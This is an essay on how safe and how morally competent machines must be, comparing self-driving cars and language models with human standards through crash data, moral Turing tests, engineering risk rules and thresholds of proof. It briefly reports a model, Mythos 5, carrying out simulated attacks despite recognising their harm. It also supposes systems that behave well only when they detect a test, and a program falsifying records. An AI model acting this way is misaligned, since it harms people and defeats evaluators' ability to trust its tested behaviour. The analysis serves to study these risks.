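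Some machine ethicists prefer to compare the machine with an expert in ethics. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" that Anderson and colleagues advocate. A machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. The result depends on which ethicist is chosen, because a machine that always agreed with a utilitarian would often disagree with a Kantian.

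An ideal judge would know every relevant fact, favour nobody and never get tired. Philosophers call this figure the ideal observer, and Giubilini and Savulescu (2018) used it as a model for an artificial moral adviser. Researchers can't collect an ideal observer's answers, so they can't measure how far a machine falls short of one.

### Careful and competent drivers

Under section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport must prepare a statement of principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for British roads to be safer than they would be without self-driving vehicles.

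A vehicle can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. A vehicle that is as safe as a careful driver improves road safety when it replaces an average driver, but it makes the roads more dangerous if its passengers would otherwise have taken the train, because it adds traffic.

Section 2 doesn't define "careful and competent". The Law Commissions, which advise on reforming the law, had proposed three possible standards. The vehicles could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest.

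The Department for Transport chose "equivalent to careful and competent" as the standard in its draft statement of June 2026. It considers this stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It rejected a higher standard, partly because nobody has defined one and partly because the draft UN rules also require safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

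The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The first British fleets will be too small for statistically significant results, and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. Police records are unreliable in some areas. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour that assessors can observe, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as those drivers.

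A short driving test is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. An examiner can pass a learner after a short drive because people who have one driving ability tend to have the others. Someone who can handle a busy roundabout will almost certainly recognise a woman pushing a bicycle. The car that killed Elaine Herzberg could steer and keep its lane, but it could not reliably recognise a woman pushing a bicycle. The department also accepts evidence from simulations and test tracks, which can cover such cases if somebody thinks to include them.

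As of October 2026, the standard is still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* says the department must now analyse the responses and Parliament must approve the final statement. Until then, the government can't use its power under the Act to authorise self-driving vehicles.

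Ministers had meanwhile presented other regulations under the Act to Parliament. Those in the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) create permits for driverless passenger services, and those in its *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) reserve words such as "self-driving" for authorised vehicles.

### The moral Turing test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000) considered a version limited to moral questions. They noticed that a machine could fail this version by being more moral than the person, since the judge might identify it by that difference.

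They therefore suggested a comparative test. A judge reads descriptions of morally significant acts in pairs, one done by a person and one by the machine, with no clue to who did which, and says which act is less moral. The machine passes if judges don't pick its acts more often than the person's.

The test measures how often each side did worse, but not how much worse. Suppose judges read 100 pairs of acts and choose the machine's as the less moral one in 45. The machine passes, even if in one of those 45 cases it left a child to drown, while the person's 55 worse acts were all small lies. Allen and colleagues saw that a machine could pass despite some acts worse than the person's, and that designers might want an exemplary agent instead. The result also depends on the person, since a machine might pass against a swindler and fail against a conscientious nurse.

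Passing the comparative test, which covers only acts, would not make the machine a moral agent in the fullest sense. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes a classification by the philosopher James Moor in which a full ethical agent can make moral judgements and justify them. People are the only agents widely thought to qualify, partly because they have consciousness and free will.

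Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object in *Against the Moral Turing Test* that such tests reward imitation. A system could pass by deceiving the judges or by reasoning badly, and a system that could do better than people would not need to do so to pass. They want designers to build transparent and accountable reasoning processes that reliably show in advance how the system will act.

The comparative test partly escapes this objection, because the machine does not have to seem human. But the test still can't distinguish a system that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only when it detects a test. Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*. A defender can point out that we also judge people by their conduct, since we can't inspect their reasoning. But we usually know people for years and see them in many situations, including some where they think nobody is watching. Nobody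 yet knows how to build a large language model whose reasoning is transparent in the way Arnold and Scheutz's alternative requires.

### How moral advice looks to raters

Researchers have since run versions of the test on language models. Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, collected moral evaluations from GPT-4 and from undergraduate students. A representative sample of 299 US adults rated the evaluations without knowing their source. The raters considered GPT-4's better on almost every dimension, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

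When the researchers then asked the raters which evaluations came from a computer, they did better than chance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the raters may have recognised GPT-4 because its answers seemed better. Allen and colleagues had proposed the comparative test because of this problem.

*AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared a language model with an expert ethicist, a tougher standard than undergraduates. In its first study, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, above those of other Americans. In its second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful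 and correct than his.

A critic can say that ordinary readers are poor judges of expertise and may be rewarding a fluent or reassuring tone. A defender can reply that no other group has an agreed claim to judge moral advice, and that advice is of little use if the people who need it don't trust it. Either way, the researchers measured only how written answers look to raters. If a man asks whether he should return money that a shop gave him by mistake, a model and a columnist may both write an excellent paragraph telling him to return it, but the paragraph doesn't show what either would do with the money. Mythos 5 carried out simulated attacks despite recognising the harm when asked, which shows how much a model's actions can differ from its stated judgements.

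### What written dilemmas leave out

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and mid-2025, that test the moral competence of language models. Seven papers used some form of moral Turing test, while 52 compared models' answers with reference answers, for example from crowdworkers or experts. Only ten checked whether a model's verdicts were reasonable, regardless of whether they matched a particular answer.

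Nearly all the papers gave the model a short description that had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. An assistant that sorts a doctor's email, for instance, has to notice without prompting that one message out of 300 mentions a patient who has stopped taking her medicine. Only one of the 69 papers required models to find the moral issue in a raw stream of information.

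About half of the papers asked models for reasons, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether a model's stated reasons were the basis for its verdict. Only three tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information before judging.

Snoswell and colleagues suggest comparing a machine with a reasonable person. Such a person reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes reasonable mistakes. This avoids having to decide which of two defensible answers is correct. But someone must still decide which verdicts are acceptable, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

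### Crash rates and the choice of benchmark

Driving has much better evidence about conduct. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, is the newest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists. It compares crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human crash rates based on police reports and estimates of miles driven. The Department for Transport reports the result as 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

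The researchers worked for Waymo, but an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, reached a similar conclusion (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Companies must report even tiny bumps involving self-driving cars, while people often don't report them, so the IIHS researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 crashes met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

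The size of the improvement depends on what the researchers count and whom they compare with:

| What was counted | Human benchmark | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injuries | All drivers in the same areas | 85% lower |
| Crashes worth reporting to police | All drivers in the same areas | 68% lower |
| Crashes worth reporting to police | San Francisco drivers | 35% lower |
| Crashes worth reporting to police | Austin drivers | 4% higher |
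| Insurance claims for injuries | All drivers | 92% lower |
| Insurance claims for injuries | Drivers of the newest cars | 90% lower |

The city figures are from ConsumerAffairs (2026), which notes that IIHS urges caution about Austin. The insurance figures are from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* and cover 25.3 million miles. Waymo's injury claim rate is 92% lower than that of drivers in general and 90% lower than that of drivers of the newest cars. Its rate is therefore 8% of the first group's and 10% of the second's, which implies that drivers of the newest cars make about a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general.

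None of these benchmarks represents a careful and competent driver. If such drivers crashed half as often as average, Waymo's cars would still do better than them in Phoenix by the IIHS measure, since the cars' crash rate there was 24% of the average. They would do worse in San Francisco, where it was 65%, though Streetsblog USA (2026) points out that this figure could reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

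By Waymo's own measure, its cars compare best with human drivers in San Francisco. Up to June 2026, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles there, 90% below the human benchmark of 6.71. In Phoenix they had slightly fewer, 0.56, but this was only 71% below that city's benchmark of 1.95. The cars' crash rates were similar in both cities, so most of the difference between the percentages comes from the human benchmarks.

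Waymo also raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Across all its cities, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with this correction, and would have about 74% fewer without it. The correction is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

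To calculate a crash rate for careful drivers, researchers would need to know how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, and nobody records that. Suppose impaired or distracted drivers cause 40% of injury crashes. If they drive 10% of all miles, everyone else's injury crash rate is 67% of the average. If they drive 30%, it is 86%. Waymo compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the road, but only on how well each avoids a collision in a given traffic conflict.

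A crash rate also measures harm, not wrongdoing. Waymo's figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault, so if a drunk driver hits a Waymo taxi at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo. The figures leave out violations that don't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Teoh and colleagues found that self-driving cars were rarely the main contributor to their crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Waymo's cars probably drive wrongly less often than their crash rate suggests.

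Most of what language models do has no comparable record of human errors. Police and insurers have counted car crashes for decades, but nobody counts how often a human assistant betrays a confidence by email. Without that figure, researchers can't say whether a model that does so once in 100,000 emails is better or worse than a person.

### Equal scores and different errors

Two drivers with the same crash rate can be dangerous in different ways, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the number of crashes. In Waymo's data up to June 2026, injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the human benchmark and almost half of Waymo's total. Preventing them would therefore remove a much larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers'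 crashes.

Moral judgements can differ in the same way. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, put 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When the better overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, the models had a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would do more good.

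Whether this bias is an error depends on the moral theory. A Kantian might agree with the models that one should not break a rule to get a better result. The researchers' next experiment, with 474 participants, revealed another bias, which is an error under any moral theory. Most of the models, but not the human participants, tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. Such a model may advise a woman against reporting her colleague's fraud if she asks whether to report it, and against keeping quiet if she asks whether to keep quiet.

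The researchers found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, with 491 participants. They also compared models before and after the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely cause. If so, developers may be able to correct the biases, and newer models may not share them.

An overall score can hide errors that are concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose 20 of 100 test cases call for action. A doctor gives bad advice in 10% of cases, whether or not they call for action. A model gives bad advice in half of the cases that call for action and in none of the others. Both score 90%. In an emergency department where 80 of every 100 cases call for action, the doctor would still be wrong in about ten cases, but the model would be wrong in 40.

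Asking several copies of the same model doesn't solve this, because they tend to get the same cases wrong, like the separately written programs that failed together. A better test for a bias towards "no" is to ask one model the question both ways and see whether its advice changes.

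## Whether the human standard is too low, too high or the wrong kind

Shaw and colleagues ask only that a machine do at least as well as a person. This parity argument has four steps when written out in full.

1. We accept people as moral agents although they sometimes act wrongly.
2. We should treat like cases alike.
3. Machines are like people in every respect that matters here.
4. So we should accept a machine that sometimes acts wrongly, provided it does at least as well as a person.

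Shaw and colleagues say little about steps 2 and 3, and most objections concern step 3. The argument also leaves open which person the machine has to match.

### The cost of waiting for perfection

The best support for the argument is that stricter standards can do harm. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a way to estimate American road deaths under different rules for admitting self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios. In the first, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. They are about 90% safer by 2035, take 40 years to reach 80% of all miles driven, and save about 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Drivers switch faster, but the cars save only 580,000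 lives by 2070.

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves compared early release of self-driving vehicles with waiting, across 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them. According to the report, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths in some cases, and at best it saved about as many lives as early release. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and says this did not influence the report.

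The 10% head start contributes little to these totals. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that stayed 10% safer did all the driving, they would save about 3,700 lives a year, or 185,000 over 50 years. Even if growing traffic doubled deaths, the cars would save 370,000 lives, far fewer than the 580,000 saved by waiting. The case for early release therefore depends on cars improving faster because they are on the road.

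RAND thought it implausible that self-driving cars could improve quickly without widespread use. Waymo's record casts some doubt on that, because its taxis achieved their 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, about as far as Americans collectively drive in ten minutes. The taxis run only in selected cities, whereas RAND's model concerned consumer cars in general. Still, their record weakens the case for releasing cars that are barely better than human drivers. The case against waiting for perfect cars is unaffected, because more people die each year that a much safer car is kept off the road.

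The argument for early release is also harder to apply to other AI systems. Engineers can learn from a crash because somebody notices it. If an assistant misleads a user about her pension, she may never find out, so the developers might learn very little from releasing it early.

### Perfection where duties conflict

Sometimes no agent could act without fault. Suppose a nursing robot has promised a patient to keep his infection secret, and his daughter asks whether it is safe to bring her baby to see him. The robot must either break the promise or leave the baby at risk. If breaking any duty counts as acting wrongly, the robot can't avoid acting wrongly.

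One could reply that the weaker duty gives way, so breaking the promise isn't wrong at all. Perfection is then possible in principle, although the results on the complexity of ethics suggest that no machine could always find the right option.

Neither version of the point establishes that machines should be held to the human standard. A regulator can give up on perfection and still require a machine to err half as often as a person, or to choose the least bad option whenever every option breaks a duty. Shaw and colleagues can reject these requirements as too strict only by relying on the claim that machines and people are alike.

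### Licences, supervision and punishment

We require safeguards when fallible people hold positions where they can do serious harm. A surgeon trains for years, operates under supervision at first, and can lose her licence. Shaw and colleagues would give machines time to learn, as we give children, but adults watch over children and don't let them practise medicine while they learn.

For cars, Kalra answers in a quote in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* that we let new human drivers on the road at a fairly low threshold because they need to drive there to become good. But a company can put the same immature software into ten thousand cars, while a new driver controls only one.

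We accept fallible people partly because they have a right to live among us, and nobody has to show that a teenager is a net benefit to society. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan mainly defend machines that represent ethical considerations and act on them but are not conscious. Formosa and Ryan think a conscious machine with free will would deserve rights like ours. A machine without such rights has no claim to take part in society, so its makers must justify releasing it.

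A defender of parity can reply that we let people live among us without letting them all perform surgery. We require competence of surgeons, and we can require it of machines on the same terms. I think this reply works, but it changes the conclusion. The machine must now do as well as a person and also face equivalent licensing and supervision. Prison cannot deter a machine, but a regulator can fine its maker or withdraw the machine from use.

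### Copies that fail together

Suppose 1,000 drivers each have a 0.001 chance of making a serious error in a certain kind of storm, and their errors are independent. On average, one driver errs, and the chance that ten or more do is roughly one in ten million. If 1,000 cars instead run copies of one policy and all meet the same storm, the average is still one error, but there is a 99.9% chance of no errors and a 0.1% chance of 1,000.

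Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they meet different situations. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of errors among n copies is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation in the example is about 1 if the errors are independent. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 3.3, and identical errors raise it to about 32.

A defender of parity can point out that the expected number of victims is the same in every case. One update can also correct a shared fault in every copy of the system, whereas no single fix can correct every careless driver.

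But the harm may grow faster than the number of errors. If one hospital's program fails, its patients can go to another hospital, but not if every hospital's program fails on the same day. Railway engineers already allow for the number of people a failure exposes. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* (Filip, Capua and colleagues, 2022) describes European targets for technical failures that lead directly to accidents. The limit is one failure per billion hours where a failure could kill and exposes many people, and one per ten million hours where it exposes very few. The paper proposes the looser limit for self-driving cars. That limit suits a fault in a single car, but the stricter one seems more appropriate for a fault that an update puts into every car at once.

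A machine that matches a person's average error rate can still be more dangerous than the people it replaces, because many copies of it can fail together. For systems with many copies, the human average is too low a standard unless somebody also limits how many can fail at once.

### Choosing in advance and answering for it

A driver who swerves into a cyclist to avoid a lorry may have had half a second to decide, and we excuse her partly for that reason. Engineers have months to decide how a car should respond, so they can't use that excuse. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* includes an interview with Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who served on a German government commission, under the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

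The objection fits handwritten rules better than learned ones. The designers of a learned system may never have thought about a lorry and a cyclist, and nobody chose what the car would do. But they did choose the training examples, and they can learn about the car's faults. If they discover that it often fails to detect wheelchair users at dusk and release it anyway, they have had time to consider the risk of a collision and have accepted it, even if an attentive human driver might have made the same mistake. For faults that designers know about or could easily find, the standard should be what they could defend after careful thought, which is higher than what we expect of a startled driver.

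It may also be unclear who should answer for a machine's mistake. A nurse who gives the wrong dose can explain herself, apologise and lose her job. When a machine gives it, the designers may not have foreseen the error, the hospital didn't build the machine, and the doctor may have had instructions not to interfere. Formosa and Ryan note a large debate about whether an agent needs consciousness and free will to bear moral responsibility. If it does, the machine may not be responsible either, and perhaps nobody is to blame.

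The usual reply is to assign responsibility beforehand. A company could accept liability for everything its machine does, much as employers often do for their staff. That would compensate the patient and give the company a reason to prevent the next error, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone regrets this one. Answerability is separate from performance in any case, so even a machine that errs once in a billion cases can lack it.

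### Acts that a good average does not excuse

Suppose one program allocates kidneys wrongly in 2% of cases because it makes mistakes about the patients. Another does so in 1%, but each time by falsifying a record to favour a patient who has given the hospital money. Judged by error rate alone, the second program is better, but most people would still refuse to use it.

Someone who accepts the parity argument doesn't have to approve the second program, because we don't judge people only by their averages either. A surgeon who saves 200 lives a year is still not allowed to murder one patient. The human standard includes prohibitions that good work elsewhere can't offset, and reducing that standard to an error rate leaves them out.

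Nobody can show that a learned system has no chance of breaking an absolute prohibition. If the prohibition covered every risk of a forbidden act, no machine or person could do anything. A workable version applies to what designers do knowingly. If falsifying records is forbidden, for example, they must not train the system to do it, must block it where they can detect it, and must withdraw a system that does it. They still need a limit on how often it happens by accident, but they may not relax that limit because the system saves money.

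### The rules engineers already use

Engineers have several rules for deciding how safe a new machine must be, and the rules give different answers. GAMAB, a French abbreviation, requires a new system to be overall at least as good as what already exists. ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires engineers to reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost far more than it is worth. MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, requires that a technical system add almost nothing to the background risk of death. In practice, the system may cause at most one death a year per 100,000 people exposed to it. Filip and colleagues list all three rules, with GAMAB under the variant name GAME.

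GAMAB is close to the parity argument, but it compares the machine with whatever it would replace, which may not be a competent person. In a village without a doctor, a program that misdiagnoses twice as many patients as a doctor may still be much better than no diagnosis. The human standard is too high in this case because it would leave the villagers with nothing. GAMAB also becomes stricter over time. Once most cars drive themselves, a new model has to match those cars rather than a human driver.

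The word "overall" lets gains for some people offset losses for others. Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 18 road deaths a year. New cars reduce this to ten, but all ten victims are among the town's 1,000 wheelchair users. The cars pass GAMAB but fail MEM, because each wheelchair user now has a 1% annual chance of dying on the road, a thousand times the limit.

ALARP sets no numerical limit on risk and doesn't depend on how well people perform the same task. If a cheap sensor would halve a car's remaining crashes, the manufacturer has to fit it even if the car is already ten times as safe as a human driver. ALARP therefore avoids a weakness of the parity argument, which gives developers no reason to improve a machine once it is as safe as a person.

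Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), on which Lütge sat, adopted a rule called the positive balance of risks. *Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles* (2017) summarises it as making automated driving an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers. A car that caused 10% fewer accidents would qualify. The commission's guidelines also prohibit distinguishing between potential victims by age, gender or physical or mental constitution, so a car that met the rule by systematically sacrificing old people would still be unacceptable. They also require that it always be clear who is responsible for the driving.

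### What people demand

Ordinary people seem to judge machines and humans differently. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a 2015 study in which Malle and colleagues asked people about a runaway trolley that would kill four people unless someone pulled a lever, killing one person instead. Across two online experiments with 316 participants, people expected a robot to pull the lever more than they expected a human to, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not pulling it. In a later set of over 80 experiments, people judged machines mainly by outcomes and other people more by their intentions.

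Surveys suggest that most people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers, although someone who cares only about outcomes should welcome any car that kills fewer people. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Each participant rated the acceptability of various death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, for either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. By comparing the rates that equal shares of the two groups accepted, the researchers inferred that self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents also wanted the risk from self-driving vehicles to be about a hundredth of the current risk on the roads.

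Liu warned in *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?* that a single survey was not conclusive. But a survey of 549 South Koreans in Liu, Wang and Vincent's *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* gave a similar result for deaths.

These standards are far apart. Worldwide, about 18.3 people per 100,000 died on the roads in 2018. If self-driving cars did all the driving, and all road traffic counted as one technical system, the limits would be roughly as follows:

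| Standard | Road deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| As safe as human driving (GAMAB) | 18.3 |
| 10% safer (RAND's early release) | 16.5 |
| Four to five times as safe (Liu and colleagues) | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| 90% safer (RAND's late release) | 1.8 |
| MEM | 1 |
| A hundred times as safe (Liu and colleagues) | 0.2 |

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) examined the reasons behind such demands. In the first study, 1,745 Americans said how safe a self-driving car or a human driver from a ride-sharing company would have to be for them to accept a ride. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The typical participant also believed that there would be 66% fewer accidents if everyone drove as they did. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded safer cars.

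In a second study of 896 people, participants again tended to demand more of a self-driving car than of a human driver. A third study of 1,925 people recruited online tested whether correcting people's view of their own driving would lower their demands on self-driving cars. Half of them read that most people overrate themselves, which lowered their average estimate of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly.

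Acceptance depends on more than safety. *Top-down norms and psychological empowerment*, a more recent study of Chinese attitudes, cites a finding that people are more willing to accept a self-driving vehicle when a human supervises it from inside.

### Whether these attitudes are evidence about the right standard

One could dismiss the demands as bias. Most drivers can't be safer than the median driver, and people who overrate their own driving will reject cars that would protect them. Shariff and colleagues call the preference for a human driver over an equally safe self-driving car "algorithm aversion", and fear that it will delay cars that save lives.

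Their third study weakens the dismissal, because people who became more modest about their own driving demanded about as much of the cars as before, so the demand may rest on something other than vanity. Equal average safety doesn't account for shared errors or answerability, and both are good reasons to ask more of a machine. People may also doubt the claimed safety. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride. Some read about a taxi driver and the others about a self-driving car, each described as exactly as safe as the average driver. The students who read about the car trusted it less than the others trusted the driver. Their lower trust is not obviously irrational, given how many miles of driving it takes to establish such a claim.

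The surveys didn't ask people to weigh these reasons, so they don't show whether the demand for a car four to five times as safe is right. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment that raises the same difficulty, in which people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. If failing to protect someone is as bad as harming them directly, people chose nearly twice the risk. If causing harm is much worse than failing to prevent it, as many Kantians would say, their choice might be defensible. The number of people who chose each vaccine doesn't show which view is correct.

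People's attitudes to road deaths cast doubt on the first step of the parity argument, that we accept human fallibility. Half of the South Korean participants accepted no more than about one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, but the actual rate was 8.5. In China, half of the participants accepted no more than about a ninetieth of the actual rate. People may put up with dangerous drivers because they need to travel and have had no alternative. A safer machine would give them an alternative, and their tolerance of the old risk would then be a weak reason to accept the same risk from the machine.

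The opposite reading is that people's behaviour is better evidence of what they accept than their stated demands. They go on driving, so perhaps they accept the risk. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that stated demands may predict behaviour poorly.

Public attitudes, even mistaken ones, affect which policy saves the most lives. If the 11% of Americans who would ride in a car that is 10% safer used it for all their travel, they would prevent roughly 400 of the 37,000 annual deaths. A few well-publicised crashes could then end the programme. Groves feared that an unprepared public might suspend the technology for 20 years. Kalra, despite her estimates of the harm of waiting, thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

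## How strong the evidence must be

A hospital might let a program allocate kidneys wrongly in at most 1% of cases. That limit is a performance standard, and GAMAB, ALARP and the careful driver are other ways of setting one. The hospital also needs a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be that the program meets the limit. The two standards are separate because a program that errs in 0.5% of cases meets the limit even if nobody has tested it, and one that errs in 2% can pass a short test by luck.

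Shaw and colleagues argue about the performance standard, which is how well a machine must do. Someone who agrees that a machine need only do as well as a person can still demand near certainty that a particular machine does so, or settle for a reasonable guess. A lower performance standard is easier to prove, because a tester needs fewer clean cases to support it. But the tester must still choose a confidence level, and the mathematics works equally well with 80%, 95% or 99.9%. Rossi set both the performance standard and the standard of proof as high as possible when she asked for proof that nothing wrong will ever happen.

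### What courts require

Judges also must act without certainty, and courts require stronger evidence when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Civil courts in England and America usually decide on the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than false. If a patient sues a hospital over a wrong dose, making a blameless hospital pay is about as bad as leaving an injured patient without compensation, so the court has no reason to favour either side.

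Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

In some civil cases where a person could lose more than money, American courts use a standard between these two, called clear and convincing evidence. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required it before a state commits someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. The court thought that the balance of probabilities put too much of the risk of error on the patient. But because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain, it also doubted that a state could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was dangerous. If no evidence can meet a standard, every case is decided in advance. This is currently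 the effect of demanding deductive proof that a language model will never act wrongly.

### A threshold for deployment

The cost of each mistake determines how sure a hospital should be. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a program meets its performance standard. Deploying a bad program causes a loss of B, and withholding a good one causes a loss of G. The expected loss is (1 − p)B from deploying and pG from withholding, so deploying is better if

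(1 − p)B < pG,

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + G).

If using a bad kidney program would lead to 20 deaths and withholding a good one would lead to one, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. Equal losses give 50%, the balance of probabilities, and Blackstone's ratio gives 10/11, or about 91%. For a system that could cause a catastrophe a million times worse than the loss from doing without it, the threshold is 99.9999%. The threshold reaches 100% only if withholding a good system does no harm, and RAND's estimates of the deaths from waiting for perfect self-driving cars suggest that the harm can be large.

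The formula treats all bad programs as equally harmful, though one that errs in 1.1% of cases does hardly more harm than one that errs in 1%. It also assumes that the hospital must use the program fully or not at all. If a doctor checks every choice during a six-month trial, a bad program might cause two deaths instead of 20, and the threshold would fall to 67%. Even if the checks halved the benefit of a good program, the threshold would rise only to 80%. Trials help less with a system that could do lasting damage before anyone stopped it.

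The threshold also depends on whose losses count. Suppose that a company would pay for only a quarter of the harm from a bad program, and would lose five times as much as the public from withholding a good one. Its threshold is then 5/10, or 50%, while the public's is 95%. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points to a clause that OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025, under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI loses more by waiting once a rival has released such a system. It could also plausibly argue that a second system adds less harm from misuse, since anyone who wants to misuse one already can. But that argument doesn't apply to systems that act wrongly on their own, because two of them can do more damage than one.

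### Confidence in a method and the probability that a program is good

If the program makes no errors on 300 test cases, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that it errs in less than 1% of cases. The confidence 1 − δ describes the method, which gives a correct bound for at least 95% of samples. The probability p that this particular program meets the standard can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how common good programs were before the test.

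In a hypothetical group of 1,000 programs, 100 meet the standard and err in 0.5% of cases, while 900 miss it and err in 1.1%. A program that meets the standard has a 22% chance of passing a test of 300 cases without an error, and one that misses it has a 3.6% chance. About 22 of the 100 and 33 of the 900 therefore pass, so a program that passes is only 40% likely to meet the standard. If 900 of the programs met the standard instead of 100, the figure would be 98%.

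The hospital and a regulator may disagree about how common good programs are but still agree on how much evidence the test provides. In this example, a good program is about six times as likely to pass as a bad one. A clean record therefore raises someone's confidence past the 95% threshold only if they already thought the program at least about 77% likely to be good. A clean test on 1,000 cases would convince even the sceptic who started at 10%, but fewer than 1% of good programs would pass it. A longer test that allows a few errors would reject fewer good programs.

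The probability must also allow for the chance that the test's assumptions are false. Suppose a tester is certain that a language model will meet its standard if it behaves in use as it did in the test. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it will behave differently, and that it would then be as likely to fail the standard as to meet it. Then p is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%, which is just short of 20/21. More test cases of the same kind can't raise p, because they all depend on the same assumption.

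### The gatecrasher and the track record

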